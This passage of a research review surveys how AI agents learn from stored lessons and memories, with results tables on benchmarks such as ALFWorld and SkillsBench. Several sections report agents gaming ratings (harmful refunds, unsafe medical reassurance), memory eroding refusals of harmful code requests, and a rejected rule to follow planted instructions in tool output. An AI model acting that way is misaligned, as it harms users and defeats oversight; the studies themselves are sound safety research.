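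The full sequences give a less tidy picture.

| Task, 20 episodes each | Without official results | With official results |
|---|---|---|
| Load dishwasher | 95% | 90% |
| Put utensils in holder | 45% | 95% |
| Fruit task | 70% | 95% |
| Place dishes | 100% | 100% |
| Collect coffee beans | 35% | 50% |
| Install gear | 25% | 65% |
| Insert peg | 90% | 65% |
| Tighten nut | 60% | 30% |
| Average | 65.0% | 73.8% |

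Official results helped on four tasks and hurt on three. The average gain of 8.8 points has a standard error of about 10 points across tasks, so the experiment can't establish that the results helped overall. Each condition had only one sequence of episodes per task, and an early mistake in the notes could affect everything after it. The 35% baseline is also unusually low. On all 19 tasks with varying layouts, the task memory reached 67.4% alone on the last five test episodes, and 85.3% with notes added.

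Still, the robot's successes rose from 7 to 16 without any outside verdict, in contrast to the drift in SkillLearnBench. Several features of the robot's situation could explain the difference. The most important is probably that the model can see whether it succeeded. According to the task memory, a peg should stand in the block when both grippers have let go, and the camera shows whether it does. A customer-service agent has no such picture of a correctly completed exchange. The model also sees the effect of every command. If the gripper closes and the object stays on the table, the model can write a lesson about the grasp without knowing how the episode ended.

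The robot also met a new scene in each episode, so each revision of its notes drew on new evidence, while the models in SkillLearnBench revised their skills on a single instance. GPT-6 Astra is also much stronger than the models that wrote those skills. The simulator ends an episode as soon as it registers success. The researchers hid the step counts and used the same closing message every time, but a record that stops in the middle of a movement might still have revealed the result.

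### When the score is right and the lesson is wrong

A correct verdict shows whether an attempt succeeded, but the reason can remain unclear. In the same robot study, in four of seven successful training episodes with a pen holder, the official verdict of success came while the robot was adjusting a pen that already seemed to be in place. GPT-6 Astra wrote in its notes that this didn't prove what had caused the success, but it still recommended late adjustments. It succeeded in 5 of 20 test episodes with these notes and 3 of 20 without them, so the advice was of little use but did no measurable harm.

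A chance failure can also mislead the model that writes the lesson. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested 11 models in 256 invented situations where an agent must choose between two tools for a recurring job. A log of at least 180 runs per tool shows that one works 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%. In the previous run, the agent used the better tool and it failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson about that run using ReasoningBank's prompt for failures. A fresh session of the same model, which could also see the log, then chose a tool for the next run.

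With the lesson in memory, the models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% with an irrelevant note. The lesson changed their choices even though the verdict was accurate and the log contained everything they needed. It raised the rate of choosing the worse tool by 18 percentage points when the log didn't include whether failures were independent, and by 4 points when it included that they were. Only the 4-point increase represents clear errors, because without that information a recent failure might be a sign that the tool has broken. Lucky successes with the worse tool had almost no effect.

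Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time after reading its own lesson, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. In one lesson, Claude Opus 5.5 described the failure as "expected variance". Nakayashiki also tried two changes to the prompt for writing lessons. Asking the model to judge the decision by what was known beforehand lowered the average rate to 7.5%. Using one prompt for both outcomes, with the option of saying that nothing needs to change, lowered it to 3.1%. Mistaking bad luck for a bad decision matters more as agents improve, because a larger share of their failures then comes from bad luck.

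A more serious problem arises when the score measures something other than what people want. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use the term "misevolution" for agents that become harmful as they learn. They gave several models a history of past actions and their ratings, followed by a request for which the highly rated action was wrong. The 40 cases covered sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In one, a medical agent reassured a user with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing. Models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took the highly rated action in more than 60% of the cases, against the interests of the user or the business. Without the history, none of the models did so.

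In a simulation of 100 customer-service conversations, an agent running on Qwen2.5-72B behaved safely for about 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. This was a single simulation, but it shows that one well-rated episode can suddenly change how an agent handles many later ones.

In February 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues repeated the test with 11 newer models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. The table gives the average share of unsafe responses, with ten cases per field. For the last column, the prompt also warned the models about relying on their stored experience.

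| Field | No stored experience | Highly rated experience | Experience and warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48% | 81% | 54% |
| Customer service | 1% | 89% | 80% |
| Medicine | 0% | 64% | 55% |
| Finance | 1% | 32% | 24% |

The effect isn't inevitable, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe responses in any condition. The researchers also designed the histories to be misleading, so the results show how strongly models follow such a history but not how often one would arise in real use. A more accurate evaluator would not help, because the ratings in the histories were genuine and the agent would need to know what they leave out.

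Memory can make an agent less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the stored advice is about ordinary work. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B collect strategies from three rounds of SWE-bench Verified. With these strategies in its prompt, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%. The researchers didn't test irrelevant text of the same length, so the cause may be the long coding prompt rather than the content of the strategies.

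Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself raised the refusal rate to 66.9%. The same instruction lowered the share of cases in which models pursued past ratings from 71.8% to 51.4%. In the newer test, the warning eliminated GPT-5.2's unsafe responses in sales, but the model still responded unsafely in every customer-service case.

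## Does the agent know when a lesson applies?

In those warnings, researchers told the agent to be careful with its memories in general, but not how to tell which ones fit the task. Not knowing which lessons fit also causes trouble when the lessons are true and come from correctly judged attempts. A program may retrieve such a lesson for a task that only looks similar to the original one, as in some of the coding failures Kim and colleagues describe. Or the lesson may leave out the conditions under which it holds, so the agent has no reason to set it aside.

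### One lesson in three forms

*When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that learned in AppWorld to edit the existing calendar event instead of creating a new one when a request mentions rescheduling. This lesson is good advice for most such requests, but not for one that asks for a second event, a cancellation or a change to a reminder.

The table shows three versions of the lesson, each applied to two invented requests. The near task is "Reschedule Friday's dentist appointment to Monday." The boundary task, which looks similar, is "We can't reschedule Friday's team meeting, so add a second one on Monday."

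| Form of the lesson | Near task | Boundary task |
|---|---|---|
| **Broad rule:** if a request mentions rescheduling, edit the existing event. | The agent moves the appointment, which is right. | The agent moves Friday's meeting, which is wrong. |
| **Rule with conditions:** if exactly one event matches and the user asks to change its time, edit that event. | Both conditions hold, and the agent moves the appointment. | The user hasn't asked to change a time, so the agent ignores the rule and adds a meeting. |
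| **Testable prediction:** with this rule, a request to change a time leaves the number of events the same and gives one of them the new time. Other requests turn out as they would without the rule. | Software compares the calendar before and after, and the prediction holds. | If the agent moves Friday's meeting anyway, software finds no added event, and the prediction fails. |

The conditions help only if the agent reads the request correctly. They also make the lesson too narrow. If the user has two dentist appointments on Friday, the rule no longer applies, although the agent should still edit one of them after asking which. The third version gives the agent no extra advice, but it lets a program check whether the lesson does harm before the agent relies on it.

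### Testing a lesson before storing it

Tang and colleagues first measured how much damage ordinary free-form lessons do. After each episode, the agent wrote a lesson, and the researchers compared its scores with and without that lesson on four groups of tasks: slight variations of the original episode, near tasks, boundary tasks, and archived tasks the agent had already solved.

Many lessons raised scores on near tasks and lowered them on boundary tasks. Lessons with few stated conditions did the most harm. Errors also built up as the agent stored more lessons, especially when it kept every lesson that improved the episode it came from. Testing a lesson on its original episode can't reveal a missing condition, because the lesson applies there by definition. When the researchers added a condition to a harmful lesson, the lesson often kept much of its benefit and did less harm.

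Their system, falsification-gated self-evolution, therefore looks for cases where a lesson fails before storing it:

1. After an episode, a model writes up to three candidate lessons. Each has a precondition, a change in behaviour, an expected effect and a check that software can run.
2. The program picks 8 target cases where the lesson should help, 16 falsification cases that might expose it, and 16 archived cases that the agent already solves. The falsification cases include tasks at the edge of the precondition and decoys that only look relevant.
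3. The program compares the agent's results with and without the lesson on these cases.
4. It stores the lesson if the average gain on target cases is at least 3 points, at most 5% of the falsification cases fail, and the average loss on archived cases is at most 1 point.
5. If the lesson helps but fails on cases that a narrower precondition would exclude, the program narrows it once and tests it again. Otherwise it rejects the lesson.

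The broad calendar rule gained 10.4 points on target cases but failed 3 of the 16 falsification cases and lowered scores on archived cases by 2.7 points. With a precondition added to narrow it, the rule gained 7.6 points, failed none of the 16 and lowered archived scores by 0.8 points. The precondition therefore removed about a quarter of the benefit and most of the harm. Another candidate rule was to follow urgent instructions in a tool's output without checking them against the user's request. It helped on several target cases but failed 5 of 16 falsification cases, some of which contained planted malicious instructions. The program rejected this rule because no simple condition separated the cases where it helped from those where it did harm.

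In one run, the program stored 104 of 380 candidates. Another 101 gained enough on target cases to pass but failed 23% of their falsification cases on average. A system that checked only for gains would have stored those 101 too.

With DeepSeek-V3.1, the agent solved 39.8% of WebArena tasks and an average of 78.8% across AppWorld's two test sets. The best version of ACE, the system that stores separate items, reached 26.4% and 68.2% with the same model. But the scores may not come from matched runs, because one of ACE's AppWorld scores, 76.2%, is the same as in the original ACE paper, and the researchers may have copied it. Their main comparison also has no DeepSeek-V3.1 agent without memory, so it doesn't show the total gain from stored lessons.

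The tests that remove parts of the system are more informative. In the table, a harmful lesson is one the program stored that later lowered scores on held-out tasks.

| Version of the system | WebArena | AppWorld | Harmful lessons among those stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 39.8% | 78.8% | 3.6% |
| No archived cases | 38.2% | 76.9% | 8.1% |
| No falsification cases | 37.4% | 75.8% | 10.6% |
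| No narrowing | 37.1% | 75.4% | 4.4% |
| A model's judgment instead of software checks | 36.7% | 74.1% | 9.4% |
| Free-form lessons | 35.6% | 72.9% | 11.3% |

Removing the falsification cases tripled the share of harmful lessons but lowered success by only 2 to 3 points, not much more than the uncertainty of 1.2 to 1.7 points in the full system's scores. Success fell about as much without narrowing, even though few of the stored lessons were harmful, probably because the program threw away useful lessons that only needed a condition. Going back to free-form lessons lowered success the most, which suggests that writing down the conditions matters at least as much as testing them.

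Testing a lesson on 16 cases also gives limited protection against harm. One failure in 16 is 6.25%, so a lesson has to pass all of them to stay under the 5% limit. But a lesson that does harm on 10% of boundary tasks would still pass 16 randomly chosen ones 19% of the time. It would take 59 randomly chosen cases without a failure to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%. The program instead chooses cases where the lesson is likely to do harm. With about eight cases, this method found roughly twice as many bad lessons as random choice did.

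The method takes a lot of computation to produce a few sentences of advice. In the best settings, software checked about 20 to 40 of the agent's attempts for each candidate, and all the reported experiments took about 555,000 model calls. The method also needs many similar tasks whose results software can check. A customer-service department might have these in a test copy of its database, but few people have them for their own calendar.

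### Testing a lesson on the decision it came from

A test that takes less work checks only whether the lesson changes the agent's behaviour as intended. *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this test in Anchor, a system from November 2026. After an episode, the model picks up to five important decisions, labels each as good or bad, and writes a short lesson about each. The program then takes the saved text from just before the decision and computes the probability of each possible action with and without the lesson in the prompt. The agent doesn't carry out any action during this test.

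Anchor measures the size of the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P is the set of probabilities without the lesson, P′ the set with it, and M their average, then

$$D_{JS} = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(P' \,\|\, M)$$

where D_KL measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another. The result is 0 bits if the lesson changes nothing and 1 bit if the two sets have no action in common. A lesson from a good decision needs at least 0.05 bits, must make that action the top choice and must raise its probability by at least 4 percentage points. A lesson from a bad decision needs at least 0.12 bits, and must either lower the action's probability by 10 points or make a different action the top choice.

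Suppose an agent tried to heat a potato at the dining table and wrote that it should go to the microwave first. Anchor stores this lesson if it makes "go" more likely than "heat" at that point. But the lesson also mentions heating, and if that makes "heat" more likely, Anchor rejects it. Yin and colleagues found both effects among 2,785 candidate lessons from ALFWorld, though most lessons barely changed the probabilities.

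They built memories from 200 ALFWorld tasks and tested them with Qwen3.5-27B.

| Lessons in memory | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 61.2% |
| All candidates | 73.4% |
| Candidates with a large enough effect | 74.9% |
| Only lessons from bad decisions that passed both tests | 83.8% |
| Only lessons from good decisions that passed both tests | 86.8% |
| All lessons that passed both tests | 96.3% |

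Checking the size of the effect added only 1.5 points, while checking its direction added another 21. The full system also stored 41% fewer lessons than the version that kept every candidate. The study's 402 test tasks may be three runs of the 134 tasks in ALFWorld's unseen set, since 402 is three times 134 and the number for each task type is also divisible by three. Even with only 134 tasks, a difference of more than 20 points is too large to be chance. On 4,055 WebShop requests, the average score was 73.5 with Anchor, 62.7 with ReasoningBank and 46.0 without memory.

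But Anchor's test can't tell a broad rule from a narrow one. At the decision that produced the calendar lesson, both versions favour editing the event, so both would pass. Anchor relies on its retrieval step to determine whether a lesson applies elsewhere. That step compares the kind of task, the situation and the available actions, and shows the agent at most three lessons. This may be enough in ALFWorld, where the test tasks belong to the same six types as the source tasks. Anchor's test also relies on the model's own label for each decision. If the model labels a good decision as bad, Anchor will store a lesson that discourages it.

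Each candidate requires two extra passes through the model. Anchor used about 87 million tokens on WebShop for learning and testing together, or about 21,000 per test request. This was 34% less than ReasoningBank used, partly because Anchor's agent needed fewer steps. But the method requires a list of possible actions and the probabilities of individual tokens, which some commercial models don't provide. On ALFWorld, it compares only the first token of each action, so it can't distinguish taking an apple from taking a mug.

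### How selection can overfit

GEPA, the 2025 prompt-improvement method that Zhang, Lin and colleagues used, tests a whole set of instructions at once. *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (2026) describes how it works. The program runs the current prompt on a small batch of training cases, and a reflector reads the results and writes a revised prompt. The program scores the revision on a validation set that the reflector never sees. It keeps any prompt that does best on at least one validation case, and the reflector can combine parts of the surviving prompts. Keeping several prompts preserves strategies that work only on some cases, but the program doesn't look for boundary cases as the falsification gate does. If the validation set has no boundary cases, a missing condition won't lower the score.

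Hiding the validation cases from the reflector prevents it from copying their answers into the prompt. The choice among prompts can still overfit, because luck inflates the best of several scores. Suppose k prompts all have the same true accuracy p, the program scores each on n cases, and their errors are independent. The winner's score will exceed its true accuracy by about

$$c_k \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

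where c_k is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.54 for ten prompts. If p is 70%, the excess is 18 points with 16 cases, 9 with 64 and 4 with 256.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured this excess for GEPA on two classification tasks: TREC, which sorts questions by the kind of answer they need, and Banking 77, which sorts messages from bank customers by topic.

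| Validation cases | Excess on TREC | Excess on Banking 77 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 (two sets of runs) | 14.1 and 19.8 points | 24.6 and 23.1 points |
| 64 | 4.5 points | 12.7 points |
| 256 | 0.0 points | 5.2 points |

The 16-case figures come from separate runs, so only the last two rows are directly comparable. The pattern matches the formula's prediction, although the sizes vary. A prompt with an inflated score can still be good. With 16 cases, the chosen prompts improved accuracy on held-out TREC questions by 17.5 and 19.2 points, though on Banking 77 by only 1.2 and 2.9. The real gain with 64 cases was no smaller than with 256. The main problem with a small validation set was therefore that the researchers overestimated their gain.

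Selection can also pick a harmful edit. In one run in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), a method called SkillOpt accepted one of 20 edits to a skill for HotpotQA. The edit raised the score on the selection cases by 15.6 points but lowered it on held-out questions by 3.2. To judge whether a gain is large enough to trust, the same study compares it with what chance alone would produce. GEPA scored nine candidate prompts on 100 HotpotQA questions. If none had been better than the original, the best of the nine would typically have appeared to gain 2.6 points, and more than 4.6 only one time in 20. The best prompt actually gained 6.0 points, of which 4.4 carried over to new questions.

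Gains can carry over to new subjects. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), GEPA selected a prompt using 24 research tasks. On 500 new tasks that shared no topic with those 24, the average reward rose from 0.702 to 0.781. The gain was larger on the original 24 tasks, a difference the study attributes to the small selection set and a noisy judge.

The falsification gate carries the same risk when it narrows a lesson. A precondition written to exclude three failed cases will pass when retested on those three. Tang and colleagues' mathematical guarantee for their method holds only if the final test uses cases that were not used to write or narrow the lesson, so their program builds a new set after each narrowing. But larger or fresh test sets require more runs. Scoring ten candidates takes 160 runs on 16 cases and 2,560 on 256.

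### Successful attempts with outdated commands

A stored attempt can also depend on a condition that nobody recorded, such as the software version. In September 2026, *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* tested agents on the 134 ALFWorld tasks with up to ten successful past attempts in the prompt. The attempts lowered the success rate from 72.4% to 20.1% for Qwen2.5-14B, from 87.3% to 69.4% for Qwen2.5-72B, and from 78.4% to 59.7% for GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-5.4 mini solved 13 tasks that it had failed without the attempts, but failed 38 that it had solved without them.

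The old attempts used an earlier set of ALFWorld commands, some of which no longer worked. The researchers corrected only the 19 invalid action lines out of 877 and changed nothing else, and the two Qwen models then solved 82.1% and 88.1% of the tasks. The old attempts were relevant and had succeeded, but an agent that copied them could get stuck on a single invalid command. The same fault may explain why ExpeL scored only 15.7% with the smaller model in this study, well below the agent without memory.

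The full method, MATE, adapts retrieved attempts before the agent reads them. It removes old instructions, extracts each action with the situation before and after it, replaces outdated commands using a fixed table, and cuts the result to a set length. The smaller model then solved 81.3% of tasks and the larger 93.3%, with about a tenth of the tokens. These are gains of 9 and 6 points over having no memory, but only the larger model's gain is statistically significant.

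For the smaller model, prompt length mattered much less than the commands. When the researchers shortened the old attempts to about 2,000 tokens without correcting them, this model solved only 23.1%. The larger model improved to 80.6%, so the long prompt accounted for part of its loss. The descriptions of each situation made no clear difference, since a bare list of corrected actions, averaging 290 tokens, did about as well as MATE with both models.

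MATE makes no extra calls to a model, so it takes the least compute to run of the safeguards here. But someone has to supply the table of replacements, and MATE can't repair a command that isn't in it. It also has no advantage when the memories are already valid. When the memories came from new attempts that used the current commands, Qwen2.5-14B solved 79.9% of tasks with the full records and 76.9% with MATE. In TravelPlanner, where an agent plans a trip within a budget, Qwen2.5-72B produced acceptable plans for 11.3% of requests with full records and 6.4% with MATE, perhaps because the shorter version left out how earlier choices limit later ones.

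### Finding a skill among 34,000

Testing lessons before storing them is of little use if the agent can't find the right one later. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (April 2026), Liu, Ji and colleagues gathered 34,198 skills from public software repositories and made 84 SkillsBench tasks progressively more realistic. The table gives average success over three runs per task.

| What the agent had | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-397B |
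|---|---|---|
| The right skills, with an instruction to read them all | 55.4% | 41.2% |
| The right skills, to read if it chose | 51.2% | 31.6% |
| The right skills mixed with irrelevant ones | 43.5% | 33.7% |
| Five skills that it found in the full collection | 40.1% | 26.7% |
| Five skills from the collection, with the right ones removed | 38.4% | 19.7% |
| No skills | 35.4% | 20.5% |

Claude's gain over having no skills shrank from 20 points to 3. A third model, Kimi K2.5, scored 38.9% with the right skills available and 19.8% when the collection no longer contained them, slightly below its 21.8% without skills. Liu and colleagues conclude that irrelevant skills mislead weaker models more easily, but losses of one or two points on 84 tasks could be chance.

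Much of the loss occurred even when the agent didn't have to search for skills. When Claude had the right skills and could choose which to read, it read all of them in only 49% of attempts, and in 31% when irrelevant ones were mixed in. Searching added more errors. With the task description as the query, the top five results contained 47% of the right skills. This rose to 65.5% when the agent wrote its own queries, looked at the results and searched again. But reading more skills didn't necessarily help. Kimi read at least one in 86% of attempts when it had the right ones, and did no better when told to read them all.

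An agent decides whether to open a skill from its name and a short description, so the description has to state when the skill applies. *SKILLAXE* (Gautam, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2026) measures this from the wording. It collects the phrases for when to use a skill and when not to, represents each as a vector, and calculates the distances between the two groups. If "create a new spreadsheet" is very close to a phrase about chart images that the skill should not handle, the agent is likely to open the skill for the wrong tasks. This method takes far less computation than running the agent on boundary tasks, but it doesn't test what the agent does with the description.

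Their full system also judges whether a skill improves the result, has clear instructions and covers different ways to do the task, and then rewrites it. On 77 SkillsBench tasks with Claude Opus 4.5, success rose from 32.5% with the model's original skills to 41.6% with the rewritten ones. The agent produced output that could be scored on 72.7% of tasks, up from 49.4%, but the quality of that output stayed about the same. The rewriting therefore seems to have helped agents finish, though the result doesn't show whether clearer conditions contributed. The agent received each skill with its task, so it didn't have to search a large collection.

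Liu and colleagues tried to recover the lost gains by rewriting skills after retrieval. In the more successful version, the agent reads the task and the retrieved skills, attempts a solution, judges the result itself, and combines the useful parts into a new skill for that task. This raised Claude's success with the full collection from 40.1% to 48.2%, recovering 8 of the 11 points it had lost compared with having the right skills at hand. Qwen gained 4 points, but Kimi lost 7, perhaps because it misjudged which skills were useful. Rewriting can combine information from several skills, but it can't easily supply information that none of them contains. When the right skills were removed from the collection, Claude gained nothing and the other two models gained 2 to 3 points.

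The method also helped on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has no skills of its own. Claude solved 57.7% without skills, 61.4% with retrieved ones and 65.5% after rewriting them. The method requires a full trial attempt at every new task, and some of the gain may come from that attempt, since the agent writes the new skill after working on the same task. Liu and colleagues did not test an agent that made a trial attempt and took notes without retrieved skills. Rewriting each skill in advance, without knowledge of the task, spares the user the trial attempt, but it raised Claude's score by only about 2 points on either benchmark.

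## Can models be trained to write better lessons?

In nearly all of these experiments, the reflector was an ordinary language model that nobody had trained to write lessons. Lessons may therefore transfer poorly because of the model that wrote them rather than because they are text. SkillLearnBench suggests this, since human-written skills helped far more than model-written ones. The people who wrote those skills knew how to solve the tasks, but the result still shows that text can contain advice that untrained reflectors fail to write.

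A more direct test is to keep the actor fixed, train only the reflector, and see whether its lessons transfer better. Retroformer, a 2023 system, trained a reflector for a fixed actor, using the actor's success as the training signal. But its actor retried the same task, as *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (Shalev, Ding and Jamnik, May 2026) points out. That study trains a reflector whose lessons have to work on new tasks.

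### A reflector trained on the actor's results

The reflector's lesson is a complete set of standing instructions for the actor, called a system prompt. It improves this prompt in a loop:

1. The actor attempts a batch of three or five tasks of one type, once each, with a short general prompt.
2. The reflector reads the prompt and the trajectories, each marked as a success or a failure, and writes an analysis and a new prompt.
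3. The program scores the new prompt on a fixed set of validation tasks.
4. The actor attempts a fresh batch with the new prompt, and the reflector revises it again.

After ten rounds, the program returns the prompt with the highest score. Both actor and reflector are Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024.

To train the reflector, Shalev and colleagues replay the batch it has just read. If s_i is the new prompt, e_1 to e_k are the k tasks in the previous batch, and r is the actor's result on a task, the reward is

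$$R(s_i) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} r(e_j, s_i)$$

For each batch, the reflector writes eight candidate prompts, and the actor replays the batch with each. A reinforcement learning algorithm called GRPO then adjusts the reflector's weights to make prompts like the above-average ones more likely. The actor's weights never change.

This reward has a weakness, because a prompt can earn it by giving the location of the lamp in the last batch. *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same problem in another training method. When the model reflected on successful attempts, it sometimes wrote shortcuts that guaranteed success on the current example but were useless later, so the researchers limited reflection to failed or mediocre attempts. Shalev and colleagues instead instruct the reflector to write for future tasks. Using several tasks per batch also helps, since a detail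 about one task in a batch of five can raise the reward by only a fifth. Scoring the candidates on new tasks would have rewarded transfer directly.

They also split the tasks between training and test by type. If they had split them by instance, the reflector could have memorized one good prompt for heating food and repeated it at test time without reading any trajectories. They therefore trained it on four ALFWorld types (moving an object, examining it under a lamp, cleaning it and heating it) and tested it on two others, cooling an object and moving two objects. They trained a second pair of reflectors on MiniHack, a dungeon game. In its small rooms, the actor has to reach an exit or find an item and use it correctly, for example by eating or wearing it. The test types included reading a scroll and zapping a wand.

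In one cooling task, the actor failed three times to find the right objects. The reflector then added advice to consider places such as the fridge when an object needs cooling. No training task had involved cooling, so the reflector must have drawn this advice from the trajectories and its general knowledge.

### The best of ten prompts

The table gives success rates on the test types, averaged over ten runs. The column of estimates is explained below.

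| Test type | Initial prompt, average | Initial prompt, best of ten (estimate) | Untrained, batches of 3 | Trained, batches of 3 | Untrained, batches of 5 | Trained, batches of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cool an object | 13.3% | 20% | 42.4% | 49.2% | 38.8% | 48.0% |
| Move two objects | 27.7% | 38% | 34.6% | 42.5% | 28.3% | 41.2% |
| Dark room | 35.0% | 46% | 48.4% | 51.9% | 42.8% | 48.1% |
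| Read | 29.1% | 39% | 34.7% | 38.4% | 32.2% | 40.0% |
| Put on | 24.8% | 33% | 26.6% | 30.0% | 22.8% | 34.1% |
| Zap | 10.4% | 19% | 18.8% | 14.1% | 23.1% | 27.8% |

The trained reflector beat the untrained one in 11 of 12 comparisons, by an average of 3.4 points with batches of three and 8.5 with batches of five. On the cooling task, most of the gain over the initial prompt came without training. Training added another 6.8 points with batches of three, with a standard error of about 4.7.

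Comparing the reflectors with the initial prompt makes them all look better than they are. Each reflector's score is for the best of its ten prompts, measured on the same validation tasks that the program used to choose it, while the initial prompt's score is an average of 40 runs. If a reflector had returned the initial prompt ten times, luck alone would have put the best score about 1.54 standard deviations above the average, by the earlier formula for choosing among prompts. The estimates in the table come from this calculation.

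The untrained reflector beats the estimates in only 4 of 12 cases, while the trained one beats them in 9 of 12. On the cooling task, selection accounts for only about 7 of the 29 points that the untrained reflector gained, so the result still holds. On the task of putting on an item, three of the four reflectors did worse than lucky draws from the initial prompt would have. Comparing trained with untrained reflectors is fairer because both had ten chances, although picking the best prompt favours whichever reflector writes more variable ones. Running each chosen prompt once on a third set of tasks would have removed the effect of selection.

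Selection also weakens the claim that the prompts keep improving over ten rounds. Shalev and colleagues plot the best score so far, which can't fall. If all ten prompts were equally good, about 60% of the winners would come from the last six rounds. The actual shares were 45% and 55% on ALFWorld and 33% and 38% on MiniHack.

### From a dungeon to a kitchen

Cooling an object is a new task type, but it closely resembles heating one. In a harder test, the reflectors trained on MiniHack wrote prompts for ALFWorld.

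| ALFWorld type | Untrained, batches of 3 | Trained on MiniHack, batches of 3 | Untrained, batches of 5 | Trained on MiniHack, batches of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move an object | 89.1% | 86.6% | 87.8% | 83.4% |
| Examine under a lamp | 66.2% | 64.6% | 61.5% | 73.1% |
| Clean | 56.7% | 39.6% | 50.7% | 57.8% |
| Heat | 25.0% | 19.4% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| Cool | 42.4% | 27.6% | 38.8% | 34.0% |
| Move two objects | 34.6% | 25.4% | 28.3% | 35.0% |
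| Average | 52.3% | 43.9% | 48.2% | 54.0% |

The reflector trained on batches of five beat the untrained model on four of the six task types. It nearly doubled the success rate on heating tasks, which is very unlikely to be luck. Training on batches of three made the reflector worse at writing lessons for a new domain. It didn't beat the untrained model on any task type, and on moving two objects, its best prompts scored below the initial prompt's average.

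Shalev and colleagues think small batches provide too weak a training signal, because GRPO learns nothing when all eight candidate prompts fail on every task. Small batches also contain less to learn from, since at a success rate of 13.3%, a batch of three contains no success about 65% of the time, compared with 49% for a batch of five. Another possible reason is that details of individual tasks earn more of the reward in a small batch.

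Part of the gain with batches of five reflects a weak baseline, since the untrained model did worse when it had to read five trajectories at once. The trained reflector averaged 54.0%, less than 2 points above the untrained model with batches of three. Each setting also had only one training run. The results show that training can improve the lessons a small model writes for new task types, but it is uncertain whether the skill carries over to new domains.

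### Putting reflection into the weights

Training can also change the actor itself, so that it behaves as if it had learned a lesson without having to read one. This loses the main advantages of notes, which are that people can read and delete them. But it can show whether explaining past attempts teaches a model anything that helps with other tasks.

In *Reflect, Retry, Reward*, Bensal, Jamil and colleagues (2025) had a model write a reflection after a failed attempt and try again. If the second attempt succeeded, they used GRPO to reward the words of the reflection but not those of the answer. They trained models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on choosing the right software function and filling in its inputs, and on combining given numbers into an equation with a given result.

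Training raised accuracy on the second attempt by an average of 9.0 points on function calls and 16.0 on equations. Qwen2-7B reached 77.3% on function calls, slightly above the 76.6% of the untrained Qwen2-72B. But accuracy on the first attempt, before the model had written any reflection, also rose by 7.8 and 12.3 points, so much of what the models learned was how to do the task. Their reflections seem to have improved too. Qwen2-7B fixed 9% of its failures on the second attempt before training and 18% after, although no control group retried without reflecting.

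The only test outside the training tasks checked whether the models had forgotten anything. On four general benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, 37 of 40 scores moved by less than a point, and the other three, all in mathematics, fell by 1.4 to 2.1 points. The models didn't reflect on these benchmarks, so the results can't show whether they had improved at reflecting on unfamiliar problems. Bensal and colleagues leave that question to future work.

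In *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2026, first released in October 2025), Zhang, Chen and colleagues train a model without rewards, starting from expert demonstrations. At each step, the model proposes a few other actions, the program carries them out, and the model explains why the expert's action was better, given what each one led to. The model then trains on the explanation followed by the expert's action. In one shopping example, the model explains that a red shirt exceeds the customer's budget, while a blue one fits both the style and the budget.

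This helped all three models on all eight benchmarks, compared with training on the demonstrations alone. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also tested the models under changed conditions on three of the benchmarks: unfamiliar rooms in ALFWorld, missing tools or information in a function-calling test, and different sets of search questions. Success rose in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, by 0.7 to 9.4 points.

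These gains may have come from the model seeing the consequences of its own actions rather than from the written explanations. A second version of the method, which trains the model to predict what each action leads to without explaining anything, gained 4.8 points on average under the changed conditions, against 4.6 for the version with explanations. Explanations also lowered performance when they weren't based on observed results. Llama 3.1 8B's WebShop score fell from 47.3% to 25.0% when it trained on reasons for the expert's actions but never saw the alternatives tried. With explanations based on observed results, the score rose from 47.3% to 58.2%.

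The simplest of these methods trains on nothing but the explanation. In September 2026, Light, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, had Qwen3.5-4B attempt 767 programming tasks and write four short accounts of each attempt, covering an important decision, the evidence for or against it, and when the lesson applies. If h is the record of the attempt and y the account, training minimizes

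$$L = -\sum_{j} \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid h, y_{<j})$$

averaged over all the accounts. The model thus learns to predict each word y_j of the account from the record and the words before it. It gets no reward, doesn't train on its actions, and reads no notes in later tasks.

With self-retrospection, the model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 44.2% to 49.2%. GRPO, which rewards successful attempts, reached 48.0% with more training, only six tasks fewer. On SWE-bench Pro, self-retrospection raised the rate from 23.9% to 26.8% according to the paper's abstract, or to 29.0% according to its results section. The model did equally well on SWE-bench Verified when it wrote accounts of its attempts without learning whether they had passed the final tests, perhaps because the records already contained the results of tests it had run itself. All the held-out tasks were software repairs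 like those in training, so the study did not test the model outside that domain.

| Study | Training signal | Test outside the training tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bensal and colleagues | Success of the retry, credited to the reflection | Four general benchmarks, without reflection | Almost no change |
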